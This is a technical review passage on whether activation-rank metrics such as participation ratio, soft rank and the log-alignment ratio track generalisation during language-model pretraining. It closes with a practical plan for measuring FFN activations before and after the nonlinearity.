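Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed two families of open models through pretraining: OLMo3, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion. They gave each checkpoint questions on which a shortcut and the correct method lead to different answers:

| Test | Example | Shortcut | Correct |
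|---|---|---|---|
| Successive answers | Earlier answers are 1, 2, 3. What is 68 − 60? | 4 | 8 |
| Repeated answer | Earlier answers are all 83. If −25 = −41 + a, what is a? | 83 | 16 |
| Flipped labels | Earlier examples label good reviews "negative". Label another good review. | Positive | Negative |
| Surprising facts | Does a day on Mercury last longer than a year there? | No | Yes |
| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

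A sixth test lists 90 to 102 facts about a historical figure and asks questions that depend on working out who it is.

Accuracy often swung sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. On the arithmetic version of the successive-answer test, OLMo3-32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

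Wen and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the swings in generalisation. They compared the probabilities of fixed answers in all but the historical-figure test, so badly formatted replies cannot explain the swings in those tests. Both the probabilities and the share of correct answers swung. One more training step barely changed the probabilities, even at a high learning rate, so the swings are not step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five consecutive checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

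They suggest instead that general methods and shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data may determine which prevails. In a small experiment, they continued training OLMo3-32B on data selected to favour one or the other. Both selections stabilised its answers in the intended direction, while random data left them unstable.

The tests may also help predict how a checkpoint will respond to further training. Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. This result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two checkpoints, which were chosen for their contrast.

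How well a checkpoint generalises in this sense depends on the dataset. Across checkpoints, accuracies on two sets of film reviews with flipped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and accuracy on sentiment was almost unrelated to accuracy on topics. This limits how well any metric that gives one number per checkpoint can track all of these accuracies. If two accuracies are uncorrelated, the squares of a metric's correlations with them add up to at most 1, so the two correlations cannot both exceed 0.71.

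### Activation rank at different layers

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues tested whether activation rank follows the swings. For each layer and checkpoint, they computed PR and the soft rank from the model's activations on the test examples. They correlated each measure across checkpoints with the probability of the correct answer. For each of 14 datasets, they reported the layers with the highest and lowest correlations.

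The sign of the correlation depended on the layer. On one dataset, the correlation for PR was 0.85 at one layer and −0.42 at another, and the correlations for soft rank were almost the same. Even within one layer, checkpoints that generalised well could have either a high or a low soft rank.

Averaged over datasets, the best correlations for the rank metrics and several gradient-based ones had magnitudes between 0.35 and 0.56. But a random metric reached 0.4 by the same procedure, because the best of many layers will correlate well by chance. For example, with 36 independent checkpoints, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of 0.17. The highest of 64 such correlations, one per independent layer, will average about 0.39.

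Wen and colleagues say only that they measured activations at "each layer". They do not specify where in the block or at which token, and they do not report comparing activations before and after the FFN's nonlinearity. Their results therefore cannot show whether pre-activation or post-activation rank is the better diagnostic.

The relationship between rank and accuracy may also depend on the test. In the successive-answer test, the shortcut gives the same answer to every question, while the correct answers vary. A checkpoint that uses the shortcut might therefore have activations near the output that are more similar across questions, and so lower in rank. Rank there would then rise with accuracy. With flipped labels, the shortcut and the correct method choose between the same two labels, so this reason to expect a positive correlation does not apply.

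### Rank rises and falls during pretraining

The sign can also depend on the stage of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the soft rank of the last layer's output at the final token of each of 15,000 web texts, using OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion. Rank fell quickly while the learning rate was increasing, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of a further rise and fall late in training. Intermediate layers followed the same pattern, but Li and colleagues did not measure inside the FFN.

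During the expansion, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. During the contraction, this match levelled off or weakened slightly, and the models made most of their improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions. Their accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases.

Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with rank in all six models tested, with coefficients from −0.62 to −0.89. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe this finding in reverse, as high rank improving generalisation. Rank and accuracy both rose during the expansion, so the negative correlations do not mean that lower rank always goes with higher accuracy.

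The correlation between accuracy and rank can depend heavily on which checkpoints are included, as an invented example shows. Suppose accuracy rises by equal steps over nine checkpoints, while rank goes 100, 150, 200, 190, 180, 170, 160, 150, 140. The correlation is 1 over the first three checkpoints and −1 over the last seven. It is 0.09 over all nine, but −0.58 if only the first is left out.

This may help explain why rank and performance rose together in the small GPT-2 models. Jha and Reagen trained those models on 2.1 billion tokens, while OLMo-2's run covered about 4 trillion, so the GPT-2 runs may have ended before any contraction began. Measuring rank before and after the FFN activation in a much longer run would show whether it still correlates negatively with loss.

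Li and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in rank in a simplified linear model. The model learns frequent classes first, which expands the representation. Because there are fewer dimensions than classes, rare classes then have to share existing directions, and variance becomes concentrated in the strongest ones. Rank kept growing when all classes were equally frequent or when the model had almost as many dimensions as classes. Real language models meet both conditions for contraction, since word frequencies are very uneven and vocabularies have many more entries than the models have dimensions.

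Other measures give similar results. Liu, Paquette and Sous found in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations* that models generalised better when the eigenvalues of their hidden activations declined more steeply. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) measures how quickly the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. This measure also fell, rose and then gradually declined during pretraining, but in some models it jumped near the end, which the paper links to a loss of generalisation.

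Wen and colleagues are more sceptical, arguing in an earlier version of their study, from May 2026, that pretraining cannot be explained by a simple account of absorbing information and then compressing it. Both findings can be true, since a slow rise and fall over trillions of tokens is little evidence for or against a reversal within 40 billion.

To test more directly whether the strongest directions matter, Li and colleagues also removed directions from the activations. Removing the top 10 from Pythia-1B barely changed its SciQ accuracy, which went from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those 10 reduced accuracy to 22.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A change in the strongest directions can therefore alter PR substantially with little effect on accuracy.

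The relationship between rank and performance also varies after pretraining. In an 8-billion-parameter model, rank rose during training on example responses and human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the lower-rank model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256.

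### Loss and rank as competing predictors

Kulkarni and colleagues directly compared rank and loss as predictors. They trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of text. Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which turns the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This rank is a property of the model's weights rather than its activations.

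Models with higher rank usually had lower loss, but models with nearly the same loss could have very different ranks. Among the 4-million-parameter models with a loss of about 6.5, rank ranged from roughly 10% to 80% of its maximum. Loss on text like the training data predicted loss on programming languages almost linearly, while rank did not predict it consistently. Neither reliably predicted performance after fine-tuning on Python code.

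Training settings explain much of the variation in rank. Larger batches raised rank at every model size, but loss first fell and then rose as batches grew. Ending training with the learning rate at 10% of its peak, instead of near zero, raised both rank and loss. The rank of the last layer's activations varied much less between models and did not explain their differences in performance.

A fall in rank might still be a warning sign if it is sudden. Pythia-14M's unembedding rank dropped sharply late in training, and its loss worsened. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a closely matched OLMo-style model, which had neither problem. Another version, trained on less data in smaller batches, gradually reached a very low rank without any rise in loss. Low rank alone therefore does not cause the deterioration, but one model is not enough to show that a sudden drop predicts it.

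### The log-alignment ratio

The log-alignment ratio (LAR) combines a layer's weights with its inputs. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, calculate it mainly at the unembedding matrix. For a matrix W with n-entry inputs X, it is

LAR = logₙ [rms(WX) / (rms(W) · rms(X))]

where rms is the root mean square of the entries. The same quantity can be written as

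LAR = 1 + ½ logₙ Σ pᵢqᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of W's squared singular values that belongs to direction i, and qᵢ is the share of the inputs' squared length along that direction. If the inputs spread evenly over all n directions, every qᵢ is 1/n and LAR is 0.5, which is about its value at the start of training. If weights and inputs both spread evenly over the same k directions, LAR is 1 − ½ logₙ k. For example, with n = 128, a LAR of 0.7 corresponds to a k of about 18.

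LAR still depends on where the activations in X are measured, and using it at the unembedding matrix is one choice of measuring point. Shehper and Vaswani also calculated it for the matrices inside the FFN, where the inputs to W_down are the post-activations and the inputs to W_gate and W_up are the vectors that enter the FFN.

Their first experiments used small transformers on 12 algebra tasks, with five training runs per task. Eight of the tasks reliably produced grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later solves new ones. LAR rose between memorisation and the start of generalisation, and rose further by the end of training. By then it also estimated well how many directions held 95% of the input variance, with a typical error of 2.7 directions in models that had grokked, compared with 24.9 at memorisation.

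They then trained ten language models with 3 billion parameters, using two optimisers and five datasets of 200 million to 100 billion tokens. Each run processed 2 billion tokens, so the smallest dataset repeated about 11 times. Five models overfitted, meaning their validation loss reached a minimum and then began to rise.

LAR fell faster in these models than in the runs on the largest dataset. Between steps 4,001 and 5,000 with Adam, for example, it fell by 0.0103 on the smallest dataset and 0.0007 on the largest. The difference in LAR between a run and the run on the largest dataset also tracked the generalisation gap between training and validation loss.

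With Adam, measuring only the weights would not have revealed this change, because it came almost entirely from the inputs. The effective rank of the unembedding matrix clearly separated overfitting from non-overfitting runs with Muon, but only slightly with Adam.

LAR has practical limits as a monitor. The clearest signal requires comparison with a run on much more data, whereas a modest validation set measures the generalisation gap directly. The level of LAR also depends on the architecture. Sharing weights between the input and output embeddings lowered its peak from about 0.68 to 0.56.

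LAR is also a poor guide to held-out loss. Keeping the learning rate constant after warm-up raised the final loss from 1.75 to 1.80 but had no noticeable effect on LAR. Shehper and Vaswani also did not test LAR on sudden swings like those in OLMo3. Those swings occurred during training on shuffled data with little change in loss, so LAR, as a signal of overfitting to repeated text, may not detect them.

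### What measuring both FFN points could add

None of these studies compared pre-activation and post-activation rank. The two can differ greatly, as they did in the 350-million-parameter model trained with AdamW. Rank at the output of a block does not determine rank at either point inside its FFN, so pre-activation or post-activation rank could still follow the swings in OLMo3.

Rank correlates strongly with held-out loss in GPT-2, but even a correlation of −0.99 over a whole run leaves some variation in rank unexplained, with a standard deviation about 14% of that of rank itself. That variation could include swings that barely affect the loss, but no experiment has shown that it predicts anything. Models trained with AdamW also had different post-activation geometry from models trained with Dion at similar loss, so a difference in rank need not mean a difference in generalisation.

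PR could also stay almost the same at both points when behaviour changes. If 1,000 directions have equal variance and the model stops using one of them, PR falls only from 1,000 to 999, even if that direction was essential for a particular task. The change could be easier to see on the task's own prompts, because fewer unrelated directions would vary.

Adding measuring points also makes chance findings more likely. In the earlier example with 36 checkpoints, doubling the number of independent measurements from 64 to 128 raises the expected best correlation from about 0.39 to 0.43. A fair test on the public OLMo3 checkpoints would use some datasets to choose the layer and FFN point, and others to check the correlation. The chosen measurement would also need to predict the swings in generalisation better than the loss does.

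## Taking the measurement: sampling, token position and cost

Recording activations before and after the nonlinearity takes only a few lines of code. But the number and choice of tokens can change the results, especially for post-activation measurements.

### The procedure

1. Choose a held-out text and use it at every checkpoint, so that any change in the metrics comes from the model.
2. Attach hooks, which are functions that copy a layer's input or output while the model runs. In a plain FFN, one hook copies the output of W_up (the pre-activation) and another copies the input to W_down (the post-activation). The first hook must make a real copy, because some implementations overwrite z when they apply the activation function.
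3. In a gated FFN, hook the input to W_down in the same way, and hook the outputs of both W_gate and W_up.
4. Arrange the activations as a table with one row per token and D columns. Use the same tokens at both measuring points.
5. For each layer and measuring point, subtract the mean, form the covariance matrix in 32-bit precision and compute its eigenvalues. Sort them from largest to smallest, because EEE and the JS divergence depend on the order.
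6. Save the eigenvalues and compute the metrics for each layer before taking any average.

The last step matters because layers with a high PR dominate an average. For example, the exponent of 1.02 given earlier for rare tokens under Muon describes how the average PR grows with width. When Jha and Reagen fitted each of the 12 layers separately, the median exponent was only 0.75, and in two layers PR did not grow at all.

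A program can compute the covariance without holding all the activations in memory, by keeping running sums of h and hhᵀ. Jha and Reagen did this for the MLP-Mixer image classifier, in one pass through the training images and with about 432 MB of extra memory. If the mean is large, it is safer to subtract a rough estimate of it from each activation first, because the difference between two large sums loses precision.

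### How many tokens are enough

With N tokens, the centred covariance matrix has at most N − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so PR cannot exceed N − 1. The quick-start example in Jha and Reagen's published code analyses a single phrase of about ten tokens. It shows that the software works, but every layer's PR will be below ten, both before and after the nonlinearity.

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate formula for this bias. When the researcher records every neuron, it becomes

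1/PR_measured ≈ 1/PR + 1/N

The bias is larger when the true PR is high, so it usually affects the post-activation more. Suppose the true PR is 100 before the nonlinearity and 1,000 after it, a gain of 10. With 1,000 tokens, the measured values are about 91 and 500, so the measured gain is only 5.5. With 100,000 tokens, the measured gain is 9.9.

The formula assumes that all the centred vectors have similar lengths. If one token in 128 has a vector ten times as long as the others, the 1/N term becomes about 25 times larger. Tokens from the same text also resemble each other, so many short passages are better than a few long ones.

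Chun and colleagues measured PR in Llama 3 using the last token of each of 483 sentences. With only a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate of PR was far too low. It still showed the broad rise and fall across layers but hid finer differences between them.

They correct the bias by leaving out the terms in which a token is paired with itself. A simpler version of the idea is to divide the texts into two halves, compute a covariance matrix for each, and use

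PR ≈ tr(C_A) tr(C_B) / tr(C_A C_B)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The two halves share no tokens, so no token is paired with itself. The calculation needs no eigenvalues, because tr(C_A C_B) is the sum of the products of matching entries of C_A and C_B.

*Through the Looking Glass* uses a similar split to remove a bias in the opposite direction. It averages each vocabulary item's vector over many contexts, and the noise left in those averages raises PR. The variance behind this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so ranking the models by uncorrected PR could have put them in the wrong order.

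### Sub-sampling in GPT-2

Jha and Reagen used GPT-2 with GELU and LayerNorm to test how reliable the metrics are when computed from 5 to 50% of a batch. The table gives the metrics' correlations with held-out loss across checkpoints. The last row comes from their main experiment at the standard width.

| Tokens used | SE before | SE after | PR before | PR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.97 | −0.34 | −0.914 | −0.122 |
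| 10% | −0.972 | −0.376 | −0.915 | −0.138 |
| 25% | −0.971 | −0.332 | −0.918 | 0.049 |
| 50% | −0.972 | −0.363 | −0.912 | −0.235 |
| All | −0.99 | −0.87 | −0.99 | −0.94 |

When only a sample of the tokens is used, the pre-activation correlations stay strong, but the post-activation correlations mostly disappear, even if the sample contains half of the tokens. Jha and Reagen attribute this difference to the small eigenvalues after the nonlinearity, which are harder to estimate from a sample.

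Some of the errors support a shortage of tokens as the explanation. With 5% of the tokens, the error in EEE was 20.7% after the nonlinearity and 0.4% before it. With 50% of the tokens, the error after the nonlinearity fell to 1.2%.

PR does not follow this pattern. Each training step used roughly 51,000 tokens. If the full batch was that size, the formula above predicts the error for a layer with a post-activation PR of 1,002, the median in the main experiment:

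| Tokens used | Published PR error before | Published PR error after | Predicted PR error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 10.2% | 15% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 33.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 30.2% | 2% |

The published post-activation error is larger with 50% of the tokens than with 5%. Sampling bias cannot explain this, because that bias shrinks as tokens are added, whatever the batch size. Poorly estimated small eigenvalues are probably not the cause either, because they barely affect the participation ratio (PR).

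Random noise is also an unlikely explanation. Independent noise would need about 15 times PR's own variance over the run to weaken a correlation from −0.94 to −0.235. An estimate from some 25,000 tokens should be far more precise than that.

The correlations also hardly change between 5% and 50%, then jump when all the tokens are used. Even PR before the nonlinearity goes from −0.912 to −0.99. This suggests that the sampled and full-batch results differ in something besides the number of tokens. In Jha and Reagen's code, sampling is set before training, so each row may come from a separate run. But chance differences between runs would not explain the gap, because the post-activation correlations were between −0.84 and −0.95 at all eight full-batch widths.

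The two sets of results may cover different checkpoints. In the earlier invented run, the loss had a correlation of −0.98 with an unrelated, steadily rising metric. Suppose that run has 41 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and only the metric's first value is changed, to match its final one. The correlation is then only −0.69. A real metric could also start high and then drop, since an untrained layer can have a high PR.

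The study shows that post-activation spectra are somewhat harder to estimate, but not that sampling destroys their correlation with loss. The correlation may instead be sensitive to some other detail of the measurement. Computing the metrics from all the tokens and from nested samples, at the same checkpoints of one run, would distinguish between the two explanations. Whatever changed affected the pre-activation correlations less. Jha and Reagen did not repeat the test in ReLU models without LayerNorm, where the post-activation metrics had the stronger correlations.

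### Keeping only the largest eigenvalues

Jha and Reagen also tried two methods that approximate only the largest 256 or 512 eigenvalues. Randomised singular value decomposition (SVD) projects the matrix onto random directions first, while Lanczos iteration multiplies a vector by the matrix repeatedly. With 512 eigenvalues, the results were:

| | Randomised SVD | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|
| PR error before | 90.2% | 3.6% |
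| PR error after | 94.8% | 53.9% |
| Correlation with loss, PR before | 0.047 | −0.901 |
| Correlation with loss, PR after | 0.575 | 0.136 |

Keeping 512 eigenvalues limits PR to 512, so the estimate for a layer with a true PR of 1,000 must be at least 49% too low. This limit explains most of the Lanczos error after the nonlinearity. It does not explain why randomised SVD did so much worse than Lanczos before the nonlinearity, because both methods approximate the same eigenvalues. The implementation or its settings may be the cause.

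The traces of C and C² give PR exactly, so it requires neither method. Only SE, EEE and the JS divergence require the eigenvalues.

### Early and late tokens

The procedure above pools tokens from every position in a text. Jha and Reagen divided GPT-2's 128-token sequences into early, middle and late tokens and computed separate spectra for each group to see what pooling hides.

The three groups had similar PR before the nonlinearity, but after it, late tokens in the GELU model had about twice the PR of early ones, with a maximum difference of 125%. The difference in the ReLU model was smaller but in the same direction. In both models, the gap appeared mainly in the second half of the network. It nearly vanished in models without LayerNorm, and in an MLP-Mixer there was little difference between the top and bottom of an image.

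A pooled PR depends partly on how much the groups' directions overlap, so it is not an average of their separate values. Suppose early tokens vary evenly in 400 directions and late tokens in 800, with equal numbers of tokens and equal total variance. The pooled PR is 640 if the 400 directions are among the 800, and 1,067 if the two sets are entirely separate. A rise in pooled PR during training could therefore mean that each group uses more directions, or only that the groups' directions overlap less.

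Differences between the groups' means also add variance to the pooled spectrum. In their optimiser study, Jha and Reagen measured the share of variance that position explains, calculated as the variance of the mean vectors for each position divided by the total variance. For rare tokens in a 160-million-parameter model trained with NorMuon, this share rose by 71 percentage points across the nonlinearity in one layer. Under AdamW, the largest rise in any layer was 0.8 points.

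A single position could be responsible. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the first token would account for 71% of the variance if its vector were about 35 times as far from the mean as a typical token's. These models use squared ReLU, which exaggerates such outliers because doubling a positive input quadruples the output. Repeating the measurement without the first token would show whether that token is the cause.

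Pooling also makes PR depend on sequence length. If one model is tested on 128-token sequences and another on 1,024-token sequences, their PRs could differ just because the second measurement includes later positions. Comparisons should use the same token positions for both models.

### Time and memory

Jha and Reagen measured all 12 layers of GPT-2 with D = 3,072 on a full batch in 14.4 seconds, using an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Measuring every 200 steps added 6.4% to the training time, and measuring every 1,000 steps added 1.3%. Using only 5% of the tokens still took 9.9 seconds, so sampling saves little time at this size.

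Memory grows with the square of the width. The two covariance matrices for one layer take 4.5 MB at D = 768, 72 MB at 3,072 and 288 MB at 6,144. Processing one layer at a time keeps peak memory at these levels. Holding the matrices for all 12 layers would take 864 MB at the standard width of 3,072.

The time to compute all the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the width D, so doubling D makes this step about eight times slower. If d also doubles, a training step on the same number of tokens becomes about four times slower, so computing the eigenvalues takes roughly twice the share of training time. Jha and Reagen advise checking any approximation against the exact result when D is above 10,000. Measuring less often is a safer way to save time than approximating, because each measurement stays exact.

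### A plan for one training run

Suppose we want to monitor a standard GPT-2 with 12 layers and D = 3,072 over 41,000 steps. Based on the published timings, the run would take about 13 hours on the same hardware.

Before training, we choose 800 held-out passages of 128 tokens (102,400 tokens in total), each from a different file. If the true PR is 1,000, this sample lowers the measured value by about 1%. We divide the passages into two fixed halves, A and B.

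We measure at steps 0, 100, 200 and 500, because the loss changes fastest at the start, and then every 1,000 steps. The 45 measurements take roughly 20 seconds each, or 15 minutes in total, which is about 2% of the run.

At each measurement, we save the held-out loss. For every layer and both measuring points, we also save the eigenvalues, the total variance and the PR of each half. The eigenvalues take only 0.3 MB per measurement, so we can calculate any other spectral metric later. Every 5,000 steps, we also compute PR for early, middle and late tokens, and once more without the first token of each passage.

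The difference between the halves roughly estimates the sampling error. We decide in advance to investigate a layer if its PR falls by more than three times the usual difference and stays low at the next measurement. For example, if the halves usually differ by 15, a fall from 900 to 880 could be sampling error, but we would investigate a fall to 700 that lasts.

If PR falls, we would first check whether the fall disappears when the first token is excluded, then whether it affects all positions and both measuring points. If total variance jumps at the same time, that would suggest that variance has grown in one direction rather than shrunk in many. We would not stop the run because of PR alone, since in the long AdamW run described earlier, the PR for rare tokens fell sharply while perplexity kept improving.

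After training, we correlate each layer's metrics with the loss, both with and without the first four measurements. If the two results differ greatly, the correlation over all measurements mostly reflects the start of training.
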